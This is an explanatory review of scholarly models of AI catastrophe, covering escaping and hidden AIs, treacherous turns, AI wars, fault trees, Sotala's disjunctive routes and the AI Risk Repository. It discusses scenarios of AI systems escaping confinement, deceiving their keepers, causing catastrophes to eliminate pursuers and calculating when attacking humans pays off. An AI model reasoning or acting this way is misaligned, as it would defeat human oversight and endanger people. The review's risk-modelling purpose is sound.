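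Once an AI had escaped, people might try to stop it by shutting down the internet or the electricity supply. Its former owners would probably still have its source code and could send a second copy after it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the AI's most effective defence might then be to cause a global catastrophe, which would remove both the people hunting it and the teams building rivals.

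This last step is doubtful. A young AI still depends on power stations and chip factories, which people run and a nuclear war would damage. Turchin and Denkenberger say elsewhere that it might need human workers, and imagine it enslaving some of them with a virus that infects the brain. They also argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that must spend resources on hiding and fighting. Such an AI could postpone its treacherous turn until it was superintelligent, and would then never be a jailed or hidden AI. The crude catastrophes are most likely if the AI cannot wait, so their likelihood depends heavily on how close its rivals are.

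### How far ahead the first AI would be

Turchin and Denkenberger estimated the lead with a short calculation. They assumed that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI, that all would succeed within two years of one another, and that the successes would be evenly spaced. Two years is 730 days, so the interval is

730 days ÷ 100 teams = 7.3 days per team.

Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that the first AI would have about seven days before the second arrived. An AI has to test each new version of itself, so a week might not be long enough for it to gain a decisive advantage, and several AIs might take off together.

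Even spacing is the least realistic of these assumptions. If each team's success instead falls on a random day within the two years, the average lead hardly changes, but individual leads vary a great deal. The probability that the first AI leads by more than *d* days is

(1 − *d*/730)¹⁰⁰.

The median lead is then about 5 days. There is a 13% chance that the second AI arrives within a day, a 14% chance that it takes more than two weeks, and a 1.5% chance that it takes more than 30 days.

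Turchin and Denkenberger used different numbers in a companion chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. With 1,000 teams spread randomly over one year, they gave a median of about eight hours between the first AI and the second. The median is actually about six hours, and their figure is closer to the average of 8.8. They added that most of the roughly 1,000 existing teams were working on narrow AI, which makes this a poor estimate of the real lead.

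The result changes much more if the leaders are further apart than the rest, as in a marathon, where hundreds of runners in the middle of the field may finish in the same minute while the winner finishes alone. If the dates of success follow a bell curve, again with 100 teams and an average of two years between the first and the last, the first team leads the second by about 52 days on average, because few teams are at the front.

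| Assumption | Lead of the first AI over the second |
|---|---|
| 100 teams, evenly spaced over two years | 7.3 days |
| 100 teams, at random over two years | 5 days (median), 7.2 days (average) |
| 1,000 teams, at random over one year | 6 hours (median), 8.8 hours (average) |
| 10 teams, evenly spaced over two years | 73 days |
| 100 teams on a bell curve, with about two years from first to last | 52 days (average) |

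The row with ten teams uses the article's count of about ten main players, such as Google, among the roughly 100 groups. If only those ten could come first, the other 90 would not shorten the lead.

As a rough check, recent competition between AI companies fits the marathon better than the even spacing. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. The Decoder, a news site, reported from Epoch's data that the top place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay there was about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead was a little over three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. These are gaps between public releases,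 and a company may have a stronger model that it has not released.

Whether a lead of seven days or seven weeks matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If an AI needs a month to become unbeatable, the first one would almost never have enough time under random arrivals, but would have it more than half the time under the bell curve. If it needs several years, neither lead would be enough.

A lead can also change after the takeoff begins. Bostrom expected it to grow, because he thought each improvement would make the next one easier. If ability doubles every day, an AI with a seven-day lead is 128 times as capable as its rival. Yampolskiy had argued that progress might instead follow a logarithmic curve, which flattens with time and would let the second AI nearly catch up. Turchin and Denkenberger also point out that a team that learns of another's success has reason to launch its own AI before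 it is ready, which shortens the lead and probably makes the second AI less safe.

### Wars between AIs

If several AIs take off together, they may share the world or fight until one of them, or a small group, rules it. They could fight with hacking, economic pressure or physical weapons. People could die without being targeted, as citizens of neutral countries would after a nuclear war. A hostile AI that does not care about people might also threaten to release a virus to force concessions from a rival that does.

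Both sides might even be benevolent. An AI that cared only about humans could seem evil to one that cared about all living things, though people would probably be safe under either alone. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

Some researchers thought that advanced AIs would negotiate instead. At MIRI, they had studied programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Two AIs could in principle verify each other's intentions this way and merge their goals. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could show its rival a forged copy of its code. To merge, the AIs would therefore need a way to prove that the code they show is the code they are running. Whether two hostile AIs could arrange this is an open question.

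In the companion chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger go further and argue that almost any AI with large ambitions would become a military AI. They extend Omohundro's argument about resources and survival, reasoning that such an AI also benefits from the means to defeat its makers, national governments and rival AIs. They define militarisation very broadly, as creating tools that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. Their examples of action against rival teams include erasing hard drives and disturbing researchers with late-night phone calls. This broad definition makes their conclusion easier to accept but also less alarming, because an AI that did only these things would count as military while being very far from causing an extinction.

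### A ruling AI that errs or stops

A singleton no longer has to hurry. If it is indifferent to people, its building projects may harm them. For example, it might surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth in the dark. Turchin and Denkenberger thought an AI was less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had supposed, since it would have many reasons to keep them alive. Oddly, their table places the use of human atoms at the hidden stage, when the AI would be least able to use them.

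Other singletons fail even though their makers meant well. The standard example, from Yudkowsky, is an AI that learns to measure happiness by counting smiles and then covers the universe with printed smiling faces. An AI might also give too much weight to tiny probabilities. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to infinite human suffering in the future, the expected suffering is still infinite, and killing everyone now could look like the lesser evil. Another might come to believe in an afterlife and kill people to send them there. An AI that tried to learn human values by observation might observe the wrong things, such as *Game of Thrones*, which Turchin and Denkenberger note was the most popular television series of the time.

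The most unusual danger in the scheme is that a ruling AI might stop working. By then it might control the power supply, medical implants and the defences against other AIs, all of which would stop with it. Worse, some of its robots might carry on without supervision. The cause could be a bug, damaged memory or a fault introduced when the AI rewrote itself. A small precedent is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules and developed one that exploited its internal measure of success.

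The authors support the idea with the halting problem, which the mathematician Alan Turing formulated in the 1930s, and take it to mean that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. This overstates the result. Turing proved that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will halt, but the answer is easy to prove for many particular programs. For example, a program that only adds one to a number over and over will never halt by itself. Engineers could therefore try to build a singleton whose essential parts they can verify.

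A ruling AI might also halt for philosophical reasons. It might notice that no fact about the world proves any goal right, conclude that its own goal is arbitrary, and give up. But an AI doesn't need such a proof to pursue a goal, and by Omohundro's argument it has a reason to keep the goal unchanged. Turchin and Denkenberger partly answer this objection by saying that this danger is greatest in AIs whose makers let them revise their goals. They still consider a late halt improbable, and expect the danger from AI to peak earlier, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power.

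### The use of the two axes

An AI's level of power rises with time, so this axis gives an idea of how long people have to prepare. The other axis, agency, shows whose behaviour has to change.

Suppose a government receives warnings that a doomsday cult is using an existing AI to design a disease, two companies are skipping safety tests to beat each other to market, and a laboratory plans to build a self-improving AI whose goals nobody has checked. The cult belongs in the column for terror and calls for police and controls on laboratory supplies. Research on aligning AI with its users' wishes would not help, because an AI that obeyed the cult perfectly would be more useful to it. The race between the companies calls for a rule that binds both, because a company that slowed down alone would lose. The laboratory needs researchers who can examine the AI's goals. The rows help in judging urgency,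 because the cult could act this year, while the laboratory has yet to build its system.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme is a clear improvement on Yampolskiy's matrix in one respect: the matrix would separate the cult from the laboratory but has no category for the race. Their most distinctive claim is that people neglect the dangers of narrow and young AI. They reason that these dangers would come first, and that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on them.

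The scheme relies on finding an accident's main cause, but real accidents have several. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In one passage, they use it to illustrate human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. In another, they conclude that the AI's ability to recognise pedestrians needed improvement. These explanations direct the remedy at drivers and programmers respectively, so a company that accepted only one would leave part of the problem in place.

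### The ladder and the AI of 2026

The classification assumes that an AI's abilities rise more or less together, so that each system has a single level of power. The AI systems of 2026 do not fit this well. AI has helped to produce computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions both results and shows that leading models still make mistakes on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

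Their test has 544 short questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each, the average for the same five fell to about 86%. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and many answers were off by only one.

Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models are now at least as accurate overall as one person on one try. On a larger set of draft questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and language, while the models did worst on vision.

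Other tests show a wider gap. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions that three people all answered correctly. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting separate regions in a picture, people scored 96.1% and the best model 10.6%, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Kelly's and Su's teams both removed questions that were too easy for models. Scores on their tests therefore overstate how often a model misreads an ordinary picture, but they do show that models' abilities are very uneven.

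A current AI system belongs well above the human level in mathematics but can fall below most people in counting objects. Its capacity for self-improvement would place it at yet another level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, largely because AI does a growing share of the work, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a seed AI as one in the earliest stages of self-improvement, probably with human help. By that description, today's systems may already be seed AIs, and their developers may not be able to tell when they have moved beyond that stage. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in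 advance.

Turchin and Denkenberger allowed for narrow systems with superhuman skill in one field, but a system that writes software, proves theorems and answers questions about photographs is hardly narrow. Later researchers have tried to describe such cases better. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal to replace the split between narrow and general AI with five levels of breadth. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes, rates a system separately on how well it performs, how many kinds of task it can do and how independently it works. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile of ten mental faculties instead of a single scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten areas of ability and calls the profile of current systems "jagged".

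Turchin and Denkenberger's purpose would be better served by classifying AI by its specific abilities than by its overall level of power, because each of their catastrophes requires particular abilities. A virus has to find weaknesses in software and write convincing emails, but it doesn't need to be able to count objects. A hidden AI has to plan for months, earn money and keep a secret. This change would preserve their scenarios but not the order in which they are listed. If abilities from several levels arrive in the same year, the dangers may too, and the levels would then give little guidance on which to prepare for first.

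### The dates on the ladder

Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, which put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50%, leaving 43 years to prepare. Later surveys gave earlier dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median estimate was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey.

A more recent panel gave similar answers in April and May 2026, before the two mathematical results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. To count as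 AGI, an AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

By these estimates, the time left has fallen from 43 years to a little over 20, but the exact number deserves little trust. In the 2023 survey, the median date for unaided machines to outperform people at every possible task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, even though such machines could presumably achieve it. This 69-year gap is several times the change since 2017.

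Turchin and Denkenberger expected an AI to go from seed to singleton in weeks to years, yet their table dates the singleton to 2100, 39 years after human-level AI. If the faster estimate is right, nearly all the time for preparation comes before the first seed AI, and defences against a jailed or hidden AI would have to be ready before anyone had seen one.

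## Barrett and Baum's fault tree and Sotala's alternative routes to catastrophe

Yampolskiy's matrix and Turchin and Denkenberger's ladder of power both classify each danger separately. But a catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong together, such as an AI having harmful goals and also gaining the power to act on them. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, therefore treated a pathway as a chain of events and drew a fault tree to show how the events combine.

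Fault trees come from engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first large project to use them. Nobody could estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure from past cases, so the engineers broke that failure down into smaller ones, such as failures of individual components, and calculated its probability from theirs.

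### How a fault tree works

In a fault tree, the unwanted outcome, called the top event, is at the top, and the events that could cause it are below. Logic gates connect the levels. At an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen, while at an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For example, a driver cannot stop the car if the footbrake AND the handbrake fail, and the footbrake fails if the fluid leaks OR the pads wear out.

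If the lower events are independent, so that one happening does not make another more or less likely, the probabilities combine as follows:

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Under the OR formula, the probability of the upper event is 1 minus the probability that none of the lower events happens, because the upper event happens if at least one lower event does.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a powerful AI on isolated computers. The AI can get out if it escapes OR if somebody releases it, and it causes a catastrophe if it gets out AND has unsafe goals. With invented probabilities of 20% for escape, 30% for release and 50% for unsafe goals, the AI gets out with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, and the probability of a catastrophe is 0.44 × 0.5 = 22%. The table shows what different safeguards would do.

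| Safeguard (all numbers invented) | Escape | Release | AI gets out | Unsafe goals | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| Better isolation | 2% | 30% | 31.4% | 50% | 15.7% |
| Perfect isolation | 0% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Better work on goals | 20% | 30% | 44% | 25% | 11% |

Better isolation makes escape ten times less likely but removes less than a third of the total risk, because somebody can still release the AI. Halving the chance of unsafe goals halves the total risk, because every route to catastrophe in this tree requires unsafe goals.

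A tree like this can also guide spending. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes the most cost-effective measure as the one that reduces the risk most per dollar. In the example, better isolation reduces the risk by 6.3 percentage points and the work on goals reduces it by 11, so the work on goals is more cost-effective unless it costs more than about 1.75 times as much as better isolation.

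### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assembled their tree from the existing literature, especially Bostrom's book and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that arose through recursive self-improvement. For that to happen, both of the following must be true:

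- A superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely. This requires three conditions:
  1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
  2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
  3. Containment fails.
- The superintelligence acts unsafely. This also requires three conditions:
  4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
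  5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
  6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

All the gates in this part of the tree are AND gates, so preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe. A few writers had suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative on its own, which would prevent condition 5. Bostrom argued that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive advantage, which would make condition 6 certain.

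Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks it is can delete conditions 4 to 6, which can only raise the probability of the top event or leave it unchanged.

Lower levels of the tree break down some of the conditions. Under condition 2, for instance, a seed AI may have a new design or may be a copy of a whole human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital description, and running that description as a simulation.

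Under condition 3, containment has two stages. Developers can limit the takeoff so that no superintelligence arises, or they can contain the superintelligence afterwards. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if either stage fails, and in the next that it fails if both do. The second version fits their definition of containment, since success at either stage keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. If each stage independently has a 50% chance of failing, the first version (an OR gate) gives a 75% chance that containment fails, and the second (an AND gate) gives 25%.

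Barrett and Baum deliberately left the type of another gate undecided. They listed four kinds of protection that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else that might help. They did not know whether one would be enough or all four would be necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each protection independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that the whole set fails is about 6% if one is enough and about 94% if all are necessary. More precise estimates of the individual probabilities would not resolve which case applies.

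### Where safety measures enter the tree

Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with an influence diagram, which adds boxes for decisions and arrows from each decision to the events it affects. They included five safety measures.

| Measure | Where it enters the tree | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Creation of a seed AI; creation of a superintelligence without containment | Boards may miss secret or foreign projects |
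| Encouragement of safety research | Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe | It is hard to know which research lowers the risk |
| Enhancement of human abilities | Limits on a soft takeoff | The technology may come too late |
| Confinement of the AI | Escape of a superintelligence | The AI may trick its keepers |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape of a superintelligence | The enforcers must be willing and able to stop other AIs |

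Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from a review board to each kind of seed AI project because the board may not affect them all equally. It could probably detect a large project that tried to imitate parts of the brain, but it might have little influence over an AI that emerged from networks already in use. Barrett and Baum draw 30 arrows from safety research because they distinguish three approaches to safe goals, five ways each can fail, and two periods when the failure can happen, before and during takeoff (3 × 5 × 2 = 30). The ways of failing include sabotage, errors of theory and coding errors, so Yampolskiy's causes appear here as parts of a longer causal chain.

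The paper gives no probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of them highly uncertain and left them to later research.

### Bostrom against Goertzel

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) published the first numbers for the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the tree to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book. They studied three disagreements, each relevant to one condition in the tree.

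Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people could spot an AI's bad values in time to contain it. Bostrom expected a treacherous turn. Goertzel thought that an AI below human level would be a poor liar and show its bad values before it learned to hide them, a view that Baum and colleagues named the "sordid stumble". Another disagreement was about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would approve of. Bostrom considered it very hard, much harder than specifying a goal like counting grains of sand, while Goertzel thought an AI could learn human values much as it learns other complicated things. They also disagreed about whether an AI with bad values might later acquire better ones. Bostrom argued that it would protect its present goals, while Goertzel argued that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though not necessarily on ones people would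 like.

Baum and colleagues converted these positions into probabilities themselves and weighted each position by how plausible they found it. For convenience, they set the probability of each of the other three conditions at 100%.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
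| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| **Catastrophe (product)** | **0.51** | **0.10** | | **0.25** |

Weighting both men equally gives 0.26, almost the same total. Baum and colleagues pointed out that even the lower figure, 10%, could justify extensive regulation.

Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's, and nearly all of the difference comes from the two conditions about goals. The treacherous turn, probably the best known of the three disputes, contributes a factor of only 1.2, because Baum and colleagues assumed that it would change the chance of containment by ten percentage points. They considered the sordid stumble much more plausible, partly because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. If they had sided entirely with Bostrom on this point, their total would have risen only from 25% to 30%.

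Baum and colleagues also used the tree to examine confinement. Isolating an AI makes containment more likely to succeed, but it may keep the AI from learning human values through contact with people. Bostrom had favoured strict isolation, while Goertzel had favoured an open project. If isolation reduced the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.40, for example, the total risk would fall only if the chance of failing to make the goals safe stayed below about 0.70. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect, but they suggested reducing the conflict by giving the confined AI a large collection of human decisions and moral arguments.

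### Sotala's alternative routes

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argued that many of the steps towards an AI catastrophe can happen in several ways. This was a reply to critics of the standard story, who often argued that too many things had to happen one after another. Several conditions joined by AND gates can make a catastrophe look unlikely, since six conditions with a probability of 50% each give a total of only 1.6%. A "disjunctive" risk has an OR gate, which means any one of several events would be enough. Sotala concluded that people have to deal with all the routes, since blocking one leaves the others open.

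Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) developed the idea into an extension of Barrett and Baum's fault tree. It covers how an AI could become able to cause a catastrophe and largely leaves the question of the AI's values to Barrett and Baum. The chapter first lowers the threshold for what counts as dangerous. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would never dominate the world, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala therefore added the "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to put human society at risk of a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more.

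An AI could gain one of these advantages through a rapid takeoff, but Sotala describes three other routes. In one, many AIs trade with each other and leave the human economy behind. Sotala cites a scenario by the writer J. Storrs Hall in which the AI population grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. In another, companies and governments gradually hand power to AIs. In the last, an AI is good enough at one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, and may be mediocre at everything else. A person in command of a nuclear arsenal could already do enormous damage without superhuman intelligence.

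The AI also needs the freedom to act. It might escape, but its owners might also release it. A company might put an AI in charge to keep up with its competitors, even at considerable risk. Firms still let programs trade, even though a software fault lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Criminals might want an agent that the police cannot arrest. Other people might release an AI because they think confinement is cruel or wrongly believe that the AI is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might release a dangerous AI because a small chance of rescue is better than none. An AI might also gain control while still confined, if its advice had always been right and no manager dared to ignore it.

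Sotala also asked when an AI would turn against people, using a simple rule from the researcher Carl Shulman. If P is the AI's chance of success and U is how much it values each outcome, a rational AI attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It attacks if its chance of success is above 20%. If it learns that a rival AI is about to take over, cooperation may be worth only 3 to it, and it will then attack even if its chance of success is only 4%. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala calls one result "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak systems attack early, fail, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Like Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI, these systems act early because waiting would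 leave them worse off.

### How much the extra routes matter

In Barrett and Baum's tree, a developer may build a superintelligence without containing it, and their paper briefly mentions a few possible reasons. Sotala turns those reasons into separate branches, which call for different remedies. Stronger isolation doesn't help when a company wants its AI to run the business, though regulation might. Sotala also drops the requirement for a seed AI, because an AI with one crucial capability could be dangerous without improving itself.

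The claim that blocking one route does little is true only if no route is much more likely than the rest. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, and blocking one reduces it only to 34%. If one route instead has a probability of 40% and the other four have 1% each, blocking the most likely route reduces the total from 42% to 4%. Sotala gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the chapter which case is closer to the truth.

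The new OR gates also sit below AND gates, so an AI that becomes powerful and free by any route must still have a reason to do harm. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 41%, but a 10% chance of harmful values reduces the total risk to about 4%. A remedy that makes harmful values less likely therefore reduces the risk from every route. This makes safe goals more attractive than Sotala's warning about single remedies might suggest, provided they are achievable and every developer adopts them.

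The same dispute continued later. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI treated catastrophe as requiring six conditions to hold together, while Nate Soares argued in 2022 that any of several conditions could cause one. The entry calls both views simplifications, since a real catastrophe might happen if two conditions hold together or a third holds alone.

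### Guesswork, dependence and scope

Baum and colleagues acknowledged that their probabilities were guesses. They had produced them "with little effort" and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They added that using views other than Bostrom's and Goertzel's could put the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They also thought their total of 25% was probably too high, because they had treated the creation of a seed AI as certain. If its probability were 10%, the total would be 2.5%. They still argued that the details of the analysis are worth more than the final number.

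That defence is fairly strong for AND gates. Halving the probability of any one condition halves the combined probability, whatever the other probabilities are, so a planner can compare some safety measures without trusting the estimate of the overall risk. At OR gates the comparison depends on the guessed probabilities, as the example with five routes shows.

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if a single cause, such as an AI that is good at deception, defeats both safeguards in 5% of cases, both fail a little over 5% of the time, even though each still fails only 10% of the time. When failures tend to occur together, the AND formula underestimates the risk and the OR formula overestimates it. The confinement example shows that two of Barrett and Baum's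 conditions can be linked, since the same measure makes one more likely and the other less likely.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk still assume independence, rarely with good grounds. The number of pairs that could be linked grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 15 among Barrett and Baum's six conditions and 45 among ten quantities.

A modeller can drop the assumption by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how likely each event is given the events that influence it, but this requires many more estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks cannot represent feedback loops. Recursive self-improvement is such a loop, and Barrett and Baum's tree also reduces it to events that either happen or do not.

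Barrett and Baum deliberately limited their tree to the superintelligence scenario because it had received so much attention, and said that other AI scenarios might also do great harm. Their tree does not cover, for example, criminals who use an ordinary AI to attack a power grid. Sotala's crucial capabilities come closer to covering such cases, and Sotala notes that some of them could appear in narrow systems. But the chapter concentrates on AIs with general intelligence and leaves out those that try to cooperate but do harm by accident, which were a large part of Yampolskiy's list.

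### Later models

More recent models start from nearer-term dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which cites Barrett and Baum, traces step-by-step pathways to six kinds of catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and concentrate on AI-assisted cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some cases of lost control. Regulators have created demand for such work. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but does not define them.

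Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and others (2025) that divides a danger into how often somebody attempts an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The modellers first use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI with a given test score would change each number. Each estimate is a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage. A companion paper applies the method to cyberattacks and finds that AI increases the risk across the types of attack it models, in some cases by making new attacks possible and in others by letting attackers work faster or letting less skilled people take part.

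Jackson and some of the same colleagues have proposed a Bayesian network, covering both attacks and defences, that estimates whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a fixed limit. If it does, a developer might have to pause deployment or submit to an audit. A third approach, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others, systematically traces how an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the world could each lead to harm. It gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities.

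These models are based on more evidence than Barrett and Baum had, because cyberattacks happen every day and researchers can test AI systems on parts of them. The evidence is still weak in places. Test scores show whether an AI can do a task, but not how often anyone will use it to do harm, and incident reports seldom record what the AI contributed. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

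Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as engineers could for a reactor. A model assigns no risk to a route that its makers have not imagined, so Barrett and Baum added branches marked "other", but a modeller has little basis for assigning probabilities to them. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure suits a given kind of AI risk, and results are hard to compare when two groups model the same danger with different structures.

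## What happened when other researchers used Yampolskiy's categories

Yampolskiy tried his matrix only on examples he had chosen. A harder test is whether other people can use it to sort dangers he did not choose, and whether they would agree on the category for each one.

The first researchers to borrow the categories used them in simple ways. Otjacques used the eight cells to organise examples from machine learning. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) treats the pathways of Yampolskiy, Turchin and others as a list of problems and looks for a measure that would remove each one or make it less likely. Some measures recur, some pathways need a new one, and a few may be left with none. Overlap between categories helps here, because a danger listed under two headings gives researchers two chances to find a measure that stops it, and they don't have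 to decide which heading is right.

The largest attempt to count the dangers of AI is the AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere first released in August 2024. They collect published lists of AI risks, copy out each entry, and code it by cause and kind of harm. The first version had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The version in the team's March 2026 journal article, *The AI risk repository*, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

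### Why the team started from the matrix

Slattery's team wanted a shared vocabulary because people who write about AI risk often use one word for different things. For example, "privacy" can refer to keeping a chatbot from leaking personal details in its training data, or to freedom from government surveillance.

To build the vocabulary, they used best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Researchers choose an existing scheme, sort their material with it, and look for themes in whatever does not fit. They then revise the scheme and sort again until it stops changing. This is quicker than inventing categories from scratch, but the starting scheme influences what the researchers notice.

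The researchers chose Yampolskiy's matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited, and because they thought it defined its categories well enough. Two of these reasons look weaker now. The paper had 116 citations when they chose it, the fifth most in their collection. By November 2025 it had 138 and had fallen to seventeenth, as newer work on language models overtook it. The definitions are also incomplete, since Yampolskiy never explains what he means by deployment.

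The team also found that they needed a second scheme. By the team's reckoning, using a language model to write fake news for political gain and using a medical AI to design a poison both belong in cell b, for deliberate misuse after release. A regulator would want to keep these apart, so the team built a separate Domain Taxonomy, with 7 domains and 24 subdomains of harm, from a classification that DeepMind researchers had made for language models. They called the version that grew out of Yampolskiy's matrix the Causal Taxonomy.

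### From eight cells to three questions

The team revised the matrix over three rounds. In each, they coded a sample of risks, collected the ones that did not fit, and changed the categories.

The heading "cause" was too broad. The cause of an accident can be a person, a motive, a bug or a stray particle, and the answer "a bug" doesn't identify who was responsible. The team replaced "cause" with "actor" and later with "entity", meaning the human or AI whose decision or action led to the risk.

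Yampolskiy's "environment" column then had no natural place. The team concluded that none of its examples involved an actor; nobody decides, for instance, that a cosmic ray should hit a memory chip. They dropped the column and gave "entity" a third option, "other". They also added a third option to intent and timing, for risks that do not clearly fit either of the first two.

Intent was harder to map. The team first treated every internal cause as unintentional, a reasonable reading because the matrix distinguishes intentional from unintentional only for external causes. But this left no cell for an AI that does harm on purpose, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Once entity and intent were separated, the Causal Taxonomy could distinguish two of the dangers that share cell h, coding Watson's swearing as unintentional and a treacherous turn as intentional.

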